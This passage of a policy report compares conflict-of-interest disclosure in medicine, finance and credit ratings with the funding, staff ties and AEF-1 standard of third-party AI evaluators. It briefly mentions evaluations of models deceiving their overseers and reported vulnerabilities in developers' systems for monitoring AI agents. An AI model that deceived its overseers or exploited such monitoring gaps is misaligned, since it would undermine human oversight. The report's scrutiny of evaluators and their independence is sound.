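Fewer payments would help patients only if prescribing changed too. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020), the best-known study of a state disclosure law, used claims from a large health insurer to compare doctors in Massachusetts with doctors in Connecticut, New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. It included only counties along the state border so that the two groups would be similar. After the Massachusetts law of 2009, prescriptions fell in all three classes of drug studied: statins (which lower cholesterol), antidepressants and antipsychotics.

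The comparison is careful, but it cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of the gift ban and code of conduct in the same law. It is also unclear how much of the fall in prescriptions came from reduced bias. Cheng and colleagues (2025) note that Guo and colleagues found that prescriptions fell for generic as well as branded drugs. Drug companies mostly pay doctors to promote branded drugs, so a law that only removed this influence should have moved patients towards generics. A fall in both could mean that doctors had been prescribing too much, or that some patients went without a drug they needed.

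King and Bearman (2017), in *Gifts and influence*, compared gift bans with disclosure laws using 189 million prescriptions for psychiatric drugs written between 2005 and 2009. The market shares of four newly marketed drugs were 39% to 83% lower in states that banned gifts. Disclosure laws were associated with a significantly smaller reduction. States that ban gifts may differ from others in ways that also affect prescribing, but the gap is large enough to make the gift ban a plausible cause of much of the change in Massachusetts.

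King and Bearman also looked at whether gift bans kept useful drugs from patients. When a relatively beneficial drug came to market in a state with a ban, doctors learned about it from one another instead of from sales representatives.

In *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, Chao and Larkin also studied the Massachusetts law and found that heavy prescribers of brand-name drugs accounted for the change in prescribing, especially for drugs with large sales forces. Doctors changed what they prescribed before the state had released any data, so patients and administrators cannot have been reacting to it. Chao and Larkin think some doctors were trying to avoid looking biased. For doctors who did not change, UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers' view that "more heavy-handed measures, such as outright bans, may be necessary."

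Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, found the same timing under the federal law. They studied 1,249 doctors in border counties, comparing those in New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island with those in Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had disclosure. New prescriptions of branded statins fell by 7%, and by 15% among the third of doctors who had spent the most on drugs. Generic prescriptions hardly changed. Most of the decline came after companies began recording payments but before anyone could read the records.

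The effect is small in absolute terms. Doctors in the three newly covered states wrote an average of about 0.4 new branded statin prescriptions a month for patients of the three insurers in the data, so a 7% fall is roughly one fewer prescription per doctor every three years. Massachusetts let doctors accept more meals from 2012, just as doctors in neighbouring states were preparing for disclosure. If this raised branded prescribing there, the study would overstate the federal law's effect.

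The latest and largest study, *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026), found almost no effect. It compared nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whom the law began to cover in 2021, with doctors, whom it already covered. Among 1.25 million clinicians treating Medicare patients, the extension raised the generic share of prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, or about two prescriptions in every thousand, which the researchers call probably clinically insignificant. Generics already made up about 85% of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions, which left limited room for improvement. Those who received industry payments got about $500 a year on average, compared with $2,700 for doctors.

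The extension added only disclosure, so it avoids the main weakness of the Massachusetts studies. But the two groups' prescribing trends differed slightly before 2021, and Nadeem and colleagues had to adjust for that. The pandemic may also have affected the groups differently. A small estimated effect in either direction could be an error of the method, but a large effect is hard to reconcile with these data.

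Cheng and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that the design of disclosure laws explains why some work and others do not. They credit the Massachusetts law with a 44% reduction in travel payments, and report negligible effects in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia, which they attribute to weak enforcement and poor public access. This fits earlier research that found little effect on branded prescribing in Maine and West Virginia. However, each estimate in the 2025 paper compares one state with one other state over four years. The estimated effect on travel payments was larger in Minnesota than in Massachusetts, but too uncertain to be statistically significant. The paper is therefore much stronger evidence that the laws differed than that those differences caused the different results.

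### What patients did with the information

Supporters of the federal law also hoped that patients would use the data to judge their doctors' advice. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier surveys in which fewer than 5% of American adults knew about their own doctor's payments or had used the Open Payments website.

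*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised field experiment on what happens when the information reaches patients. It took place at a large US academic hospital in 2015 and 2016 and included 1,903 patients who had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients received reminder letters that disclosed the doctor's financial ties, and some of those letters also explained the risks of such ties, the benefits or both. The other patients received letters with no disclosure.

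Patients who received the disclosure were no more likely to cancel or miss the appointment. The researchers could survey 1,276 patients afterwards, and 867 replied. Those who had received the disclosure knew more about their doctor's payments but trusted the doctor and the hospital as much as the others did. Explaining the risks or the benefits made no significant difference.

This experiment is the strongest evidence on patients because it used random assignment and no other reform interfered. It shows that a letter can inform patients without driving them away. However, it gives no sign that they discounted the advice, and it did not record whether they questioned a prescription or asked for a cheaper drug. The letter also avoided the pressure that Sah and colleagues found in their lottery experiments, because the doctor did not disclose the conflict in person. Patients at an academic hospital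 may have good reasons to stay with a specialist whatever they learn, since changing doctors is slow and the next one may have similar ties.

A national database may lower trust even among people who don't know of any payments to their own doctor. Kanter and colleagues surveyed the same adults in September 2014, around the time of the first release, and again two years later. They compared people in the three states that had already published payments with people in the rest of the country. Trust in one's own doctor fell by 0.56 points more in the newly covered states, on a scale from 5 to 25 where the average was 20.5. It fell whether or not people knew that their doctor had received payments. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points.

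Press reports about large payments to a minority of doctors could explain why trust fell among people who never looked anything up. If so, patients discounted all doctors, including those who had refused every payment, just as Kesselheim's internists discounted good and bad trials alike. The decline is small, though, and the comparison group had only 144 people. Kanter and colleagues also analysed only patients who kept the same doctor, so their results exclude anyone who lost enough trust to leave.

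### Mortgage brokers

Disclosure can lead audiences to discount an assessment too much when they already have better information. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers tell borrowers how much the lender was paying them. Lenders often paid brokers more for loans with higher interest rates, so a broker could earn more by finding the borrower a worse deal.

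In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans. Some customers also saw a disclosure of the broker's pay on one of the loans. About two-thirds of the customers who saw the disclosure could tell which loan was cheaper, compared with about nine in ten of those who didn't, and more of them chose the costlier loan. The disclosure also biased customers against the broker's loan when it cost the same as a direct lender's, or less.

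The customers could see the cost of each loan, so they did not need to estimate the broker's bias. That cost already included the broker's pay, but many customers seem to have counted it again. The proposal also would have required only brokers to disclose what they earned from a loan, although direct lenders profit from loans too, for example by selling them to investors. Borrowers therefore penalised whichever seller had to disclose.

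Only the forms differed between customers, so the design isolates the effect of disclosure well. But the customers were not borrowing real money, and because no broker took part, the test could not show whether brokers who had to reveal their pay would have offered better loans. The Federal Reserve later went beyond disclosure, and since April 2011 lenders have not been allowed to pay brokers more for a loan with a higher interest rate.

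### Auditors and stock analysts

From February 2001 the SEC required US companies to publish what they paid their auditor for the audit and for other work, such as consulting. Enron's filing that spring showed that it had paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Investors could read those figures months before the company collapsed, but they could not tell from them whether the audit was sound.

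The new data let researchers test whether consulting fees made auditors more lenient. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that paid their auditor relatively more for nonaudit services were more likely to report profits just good enough to meet analysts' forecasts. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, adjusted better for company performance and found no systematic evidence that the fees had made auditors more lenient.

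Both studies examine the conflict of interest, but they do not show whether publishing the fees made auditors stricter, because there were no comparable public figures for the years just before. Within about 18 months of the disclosure rule, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling many of these services to the companies they audited. Any later improvement could be due to the ban, to new inspections of audit firms, or to fear within the profession after Andersen's collapse.

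In 2002, new stock exchange and industry rules made brokerage firms disclose recent banking business with the companies their analysts covered and publish the share of their recommendations that were "buy", "hold" and "sell". The same rules restricted how banks could pay and supervise analysts. In 2003, ten large banks agreed to a settlement of about $1.4 billion that further separated their analysts from their bankers and required the banks to pay for independent research.

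In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), Kadan, Madureira and colleagues compared recommendations before and after these reforms. Optimistic recommendations became less common, and analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend it strongly. Analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations, and recommendations became less informative overall. Disclosure may not have caused the drop in bias, because it was only one of several reforms, and share prices had fallen sharply since 2000, which would have made analysts more pessimistic anyway.

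The rule that each firm must publish its mix of recommendations is more promising than a bare statement of a conflict because it gives the audience an idea of how far the firm leans toward "buy". Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, Holds, and Sells*, found that stocks upgraded to "buy" by firms that seldom said "buy" did better than stocks upgraded by firms that said it often. An investor could use the published mix to discount advice more heavily when it came from a firm that often said "buy". The information is therefore useful, but the finding doesn't show that small investors, who had taken recommendations literally in the 1990s, began to use it.

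### Credit ratings

Credit rating is the closest of these cases to a developer paying for its own safety test, but it offers the least evidence about disclosure. The SEC required all registered agencies to disclose the conflict at the same time, so there was no similar group of exempt agencies to compare them with. Investors had known for decades that issuers paid for ratings, so the disclosures may have told them little. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then changed much else, including the agencies' legal liability. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies gave lower ratings afterwards but also issued more false warnings, which they attribute to agencies protecting their reputations. The study cannot isolate the effect of disclosure.

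Researchers have had more success isolating the effect of the payment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's, which began charging bond issuers in 1970, with ratings from Standard & Poor's (S&P), which began in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to the level of Moody's, and they rose more for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees. The comparison with Moody's rules out most other explanations, such as a general improvement in the bonds.

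India's securities regulator made rating agencies disclose what each issuer paid them for services other than ratings, which allowed a more detailed test. In *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) found that agencies rated issuers that paid them for such services higher than other agencies rated the same issuers. Those issuers also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, and both gaps grew with the amount paid.

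None of these studies isolates what happens to ratings, or to investors, when an agency discloses that issuers pay. Baghai and Becker show that a more specific disclosure can reveal which ratings to doubt and roughly how much, because the Indian figures included the client and the amount. A statement that "issuers pay us" applies equally to every rating an agency issues, so investors can't use it to tell which ratings are generous.

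## Who pays for AI evaluations, and what do evaluators disclose about it?

Developers do most of the testing they report when they release a model. The few outside evaluators get their money from donations, governments, fees from developers, or a mix of these. Some refuse developers' money, while others charge market rates, and they vary in how much they disclose about who pays them. In November 2026 a critic argued that even evaluators who charge nothing are not independent, because their donors invest in developers and staff move between evaluators and developers.

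### Who does the testing

A developer usually tests a new model itself and publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities and risks. Developers may also let outsiders test the model, but this is voluntary, and few take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), an overview of the field, names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators. It also names two government agencies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

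OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its post *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5 it arranged tests of how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. An outside evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, no matter who pays the evaluator's staff.

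Evaluators and developers began to work more closely together in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for instance, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

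### A map of the funding

For *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. About 166 came from outside evaluators, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than if funders and evaluators had been paired at random.

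Concentrated funding matters because readers tend to treat agreement between evaluators as confirmation. If five evaluators with unrelated funders all call a model safe, their separate biases may cancel out, but if one foundation funds all five, any bias that comes from the foundation is in every verdict, and averaging them does not remove it.

The researchers could count only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. If developers paid for 30 of 100 outside evaluations but the evaluators disclosed this in only half of those cases, the map would show 15, and readers could not tell that 15 more were missing. If evaluators who take developers' money are also the least likely to disclose it, the true share of evaluations that developers fund is higher than the map shows. The map could also overstate how concentrated the funding is, because evaluators often name only their large donors.

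The 68% figure also covers only the tests that developers chose to cite, and it counts a quick benchmark the same as a review that took months. Outsiders publish many evaluations that never appear in a system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study of testing for harms such as bias and loss of privacy, drew on 186 release reports from developers and 248 sources from third parties. It found that developers' own reporting on these harms was sparse and often superficial.

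### Four evaluators' policies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. Its funding comes from donations, apart from a small contract to give the European AI Office technical help. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew and Packard foundations, and the UK AI Security Institute. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

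METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and METR's *Why donate?* says it also cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. METR was previously open to gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR does accept model access and "significant free tokens" from developers, who normally charge for using a model by the token, a unit of text. METR uses the tokens for its general research as well as for evaluations. It discloses the gift but not what the tokens would have cost, so readers have to guess its size. The tokens may also be harder to replace than cash. If one foundation stops giving, METR can look for another, but only Anthropic can provide Anthropic's unreleased models.

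FAR.AI, another nonprofit, does some paid consulting for developers. In *We are committed to transparency*, it commits to taking no more than 10% of its annual revenue from for-profit developers, including charities that act on their behalf. It charges them market rates where practical, because it does not want donors to subsidise private companies. The SEC also has a 10% limit for rating agencies, but it applies to each client, so an agency with enough issuers as clients can earn nearly all its income from them. FAR.AI's limit is much stricter because it covers all for-profit developers together, but FAR.AI sets and polices that limit itself.

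FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for these developers, and to say in its publications whether paid work informed them. Its transparency page links to tax filings for 2022 to 2024 but does not give the fraction. Some of its paid work never becomes public because it signs non-disclosure agreements that often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models. It says it will not sign anything that limits what it can say about publicly available models.

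Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, provides much more detail about its donors. Its *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, which is about 95% of the total value of donations with a published amount. This includes $22.7 million given in October 2026.

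Epoch lists its clients separately, without saying how much each paid, and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, as well as government bodies and investment firms. Epoch discloses that it evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, and wants full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

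Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field develops better arrangements. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

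| Evaluator | What developers provide | Main limits | Figures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Access and free tokens, but no money | No donations from developers' employees | Donors' names; total raised |
| FAR.AI | Market-rate fees | Developers supply at most 10% of revenue | Promises to publish developers' share |
| Epoch AI | Fees at or above consultants' rates | Editorial independence | Donations by amount; clients by name only |
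| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | No pay tied to results; no other grants or investments from clients | None in its published norms |

Apollo's rule against pay that depends on the outcome stops a developer from buying a particular result, but evaluators still have an incentive to please developers to get repeat business, a problem familiar from credit ratings. There are only a handful of large developers, so an evaluator that loses one may lose a substantial part of its market. Apollo's norms set no limit on how much of its income can come from a single developer, although they describe only part of its internal policy.

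To judge an evaluation by its funding, a reader would need to know how much the developer paid and how much the evaluator depended on that money. In these policies, none of the three evaluators that charge developers gives figures like those India's rating agencies had to publish. The share that FAR.AI has promised to disclose would come closest, but it would combine all developers into one number.

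### FrontierMath

Epoch became more open after a public embarrassment. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had funded it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

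OpenAI's funding became widely known only in January 2025, when critics complained that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was holding back a set of problems OpenAI had not seen. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

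With FrontierMath, the danger was that OpenAI might have gained an advantage from seeing the problems, not that Epoch would score its sponsor generously, as a credit rating agency might. The problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so Epoch had little room to favour OpenAI in the scoring. A note that "OpenAI supported this work" would not have alerted readers to the possible advantage, because it does not say who had access to the problems.

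Some of the mathematicians might also have refused to write problems for the benchmark if they had known that OpenAI owned it and could read it. Sah and Loewenstein's experiments suggest that disclosure does most good when it leads people to avoid conflicts of interest, which they can only do if they know about them.

Epoch now pledges to disclose both research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It lists OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath. It also lists two projects for OpenAI in 2026, one to audit the benchmark's data and one to build a verifier for a newer version made of open problems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, supported the pilot of that version. This is an improvement, but it depends on Epoch's good faith, because outsiders cannot find an agreement that Epoch leaves out. For example, a survey of AI benchmark funding in early December 2024 would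 have missed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath.

### Ties through donors and staff

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks that looking for fees misses most of the problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations whose open letter asked AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". He finds that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay to set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

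Public records show some of these ties. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, supports Epoch and METR. As stated to donors, METR's rule against donations from developers' employees does not mention investors.

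Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the evaluators. He doubts that putting a charity between the companies and the evaluators would reassure anyone. He expects some to object that certain donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, and replies that he is criticising the structure and how the public will see it, whatever any individual intends.

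His map of the connections shows conflicts of interest, since people with a stake in developers help to pay for evaluators, but it doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding as a result. Researchers have measured how issuers' fees affect credit ratings, but no comparable study exists for donors with shares in AI developers, so there is no good basis yet for treating indirect ties as a bigger problem than fees. For an evaluator like METR that takes no fees, though, the remaining concerns are indirect ties and free access.

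A donor's influence is also harder to correct for than a fee's, because it could bias the assessment in either direction. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might support an evaluator that tests both Anthropic and OpenAI. As a shareholder, the donor gains from a favorable verdict on Anthropic and perhaps from a harsh one on OpenAI. But many of these donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and such a donor might welcome harsh verdicts on both. Readers who learn of the donation therefore know there is a conflict but not which way to correct for it.

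Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out METR staff for their ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much work on catastrophic risk.

The ties through staff are more specific. Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), gives several cases:

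- One of the people who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and is among those credited in a METR report that covered OpenAI.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November 2026, had taken investment from Anthropic in 2025.

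The job talks look like the most serious of these, because the evaluator's own prospects could depend on pleasing the company during the assessment. They resemble a fee paid to the evaluator personally. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's published account of its process, so readers of that account could allow for them. The former employee is a weaker case, because someone who has left a company may be loyal to it or may have left over disagreements with it, and a reader can't tell which from a list of past jobs.

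Goodfire's position is the most complicated because it may have reasons both to please OpenAI and to favour Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its assessment. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic may still own part of Goodfire, though the public announcements do not show that it has any control.

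The evaluators have answered only some of these questions. After the first post, people involved in the forum referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the forum published in December 2025, and he replied that it has loopholes. METR had faced similar questions in September over its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also said that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

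An evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know where to look for problems, and a rule excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would exclude many of the people most able to find them. This is a good argument for tolerating conflicts of interest, but it does not make them smaller. Other professions limit the damage with waiting periods, or by letting experts with ties advise but not vote. Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use the advise-but-not-vote rule when they write treatment guidelines.

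### A critical review by an unpaid evaluator

An obvious defence of METR is that it criticises the companies it works with. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that part of the report and announced in May that it did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion.

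Most of the criticism in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns a staff survey. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

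Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer than that. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had received only summaries of them. It noted that following up only with the people who gave worrying answers could push results towards low risk. Staff also saw a heading that described the survey as a main input for "ruling out" a higher risk level.

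METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

This review shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access, accept its free tokens, and still publish a detailed account of where the developer's reasoning fails. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication and did not use it. This is stronger evidence than most of the policies above, which only describe what an evaluator intends to do.

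A single critical review does not show that METR is unbiased. If reviewers scored reports out of 100, with 50 as the pass mark, and a grateful reviewer added 10 points to every score, a report that deserved 30 would get 40 and still fail. The bias would turn a fail into a pass only for reports that deserved between 40 and 50. METR's criticism also did Anthropic fairly little harm, because METR accepted the conclusion and disputed only the argument for it.

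The review also doesn't show that METR was critical because it was unpaid. Apollo might have found the same flaws for a fee. To isolate the effect of payment, someone would have to give the same report to paid and unpaid evaluators and compare their verdicts, much as researchers compared Moody's and S&P ratings of the same bonds. Selection is also a problem, because outsiders see only the reviews that developers allow evaluators to publish.

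A longer record would be better evidence, and METR has begun to build one. In March 2026 it reported new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October it reported new ones in OpenAI's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

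## What do standards and laws ask AI evaluators to disclose?

The most detailed rules on AI evaluators' conflicts of interest are voluntary, and evaluators wrote them. AEF-1, a standard from December 2025, bars a developer from controlling its evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose lesser ties. A critic has since shown that its checklist misses some serious ties, such as a pending job offer. An open letter from the same group of evaluators would go further and forbid some ties. Governments have begun to call for outside audits of developers. But the European Union is still working out how to measure an evaluator's independence, and the White House's agreement with six AI companies does not define independence.

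### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded the Forum and chairs it. People who work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write the standard, so evaluators are applying rules that they wrote for themselves.

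Much of AEF-1 concerns whether an evaluator can do the job properly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the four conditions for this as access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can also examine its inner workings. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results. These conditions matter because a developer can bias a result without paying anyone. If it gives an evaluator three days with a model that needs three weeks of testing, the evaluator will probably find less.

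AEF-1 prohibits some conflicts of interest and requires evaluators to disclose others. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any shares in the evaluator held by a competitor of the developer. AEF-1 ends with a checklist of questions based on its conditions, and evaluators can publish their answers with their reports, as METR has done.

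Control is a high threshold. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer has a strong reason to keep that client happy, but a developer with no ownership stake or board seat might well not count as controlling the evaluator. The SEC's 10% limit for rating agencies avoids this question because it applies whether or not the client ever told the agency what to do.

The duty to disclose covers ties that fall short of control. A fee from the developer is an obvious conflict, so an evaluator that took one would have to disclose that it was paid, but the general wording of section 2.4 does not require it to state the amount.

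Section 2.3 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a policy, which can include figures. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. METR also uses AEF-1 but refuses such donations. The standard lets evaluators decide whether to accept them, because employees who give their own money are not the developer.

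### Questions the checklist leaves out

In his second Forum post, on December 3, Bak-Coleman compared AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science, and looked for real evaluations with conflicts that AEF-1 had missed.

His best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026. One question on the checklist is whether any staff working on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". METR answered "No", although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was accurate, because talking to a company about a job is not working for it.

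METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere in its account of the assessment, as section 2.4 arguably requires, since such talks are a potential conflict. The weakness is in the checklist, which narrows a broad duty to a few specific questions. A hurried reader may look only at the checklist and take "No" to mean that the evaluators had no personal stake in pleasing Anthropic. A less scrupulous evaluator could also answer the questions correctly and disclose nothing more.

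AEF-1's question does not cover past ties, so a researcher who left a developer on Friday and began evaluating it on Monday could truthfully answer "No". The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred "within the 48 months prior to manuscript submission", and Bak-Coleman reports that every conflict policy he has read, including that of the medical journal *JAMA*, covers some recent period. The table applies AEF-1's question and the *PNAS* window to five ties that an evaluator might have with the developer.

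| Evaluator's tie to the developer | Covered by AEF-1's employment question? | Covered by *PNAS*'s 48-month window? |
|---|---|---|
| Works there now | Yes | Yes |
| Left eight months ago | No | Yes |
| Finished a consulting contract two years ago | No | Yes |
| Left five years ago | No | No |
| Is discussing a job there | No | Unclear |

The former OpenAI employee at METR and the Transluce co-author who had consulted for OpenAI would both fall in the middle rows. The checklist in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 does not mention the former employee's work at OpenAI. A journal would have expected both men to mention their connection to the company.

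A 48-month window counted back from May 2026 reaches May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nearly everyone who has worked on a modern chatbot inside a company would have something to disclose. A bare list of former employers would not help readers much, because they would also need to know what each person did there, when they left, and whether they still own shares. That is a reason to ask for more detail, not to leave the question out.

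A rule about past ties would not cover the job talks, because the temptation there comes from a possible future job. US federal law is stricter for government officials, who may not work on a matter that affects the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. An equivalent rule for evaluators would have taken METR's evaluator off the Anthropic assessment or delayed the talks until it was over.

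Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends, colleagues and donors. He imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator that their father's charity helps to fund. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts. The story is exaggerated, but most of its elements have real counterparts.

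His complaint about AEF-1's length is less convincing. It runs to about 19 pages, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers conflicts of interest in about one, but AEF-1 also deals with access, computing power and methods, which a journal's conflict policy does not. His point about its sources is stronger. He finds that nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, that about a third are self-citations, and that none engages with the large literature on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 could have taken a look-back period from almost any journal's instructions.

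News coverage in the days after his second post reported no public reply from the Forum. The Forum could resolve the employment question with a sentence or two, and it labelled the standard version 1, so changes would not be surprising.

### When a competitor has the stake

Section 2.2 applies only to the developer whose model is being tested. As Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and Anthropic could control one that assesses OpenAI, without breaking that rule. AEF-1 would require only disclosure of the shareholdings.

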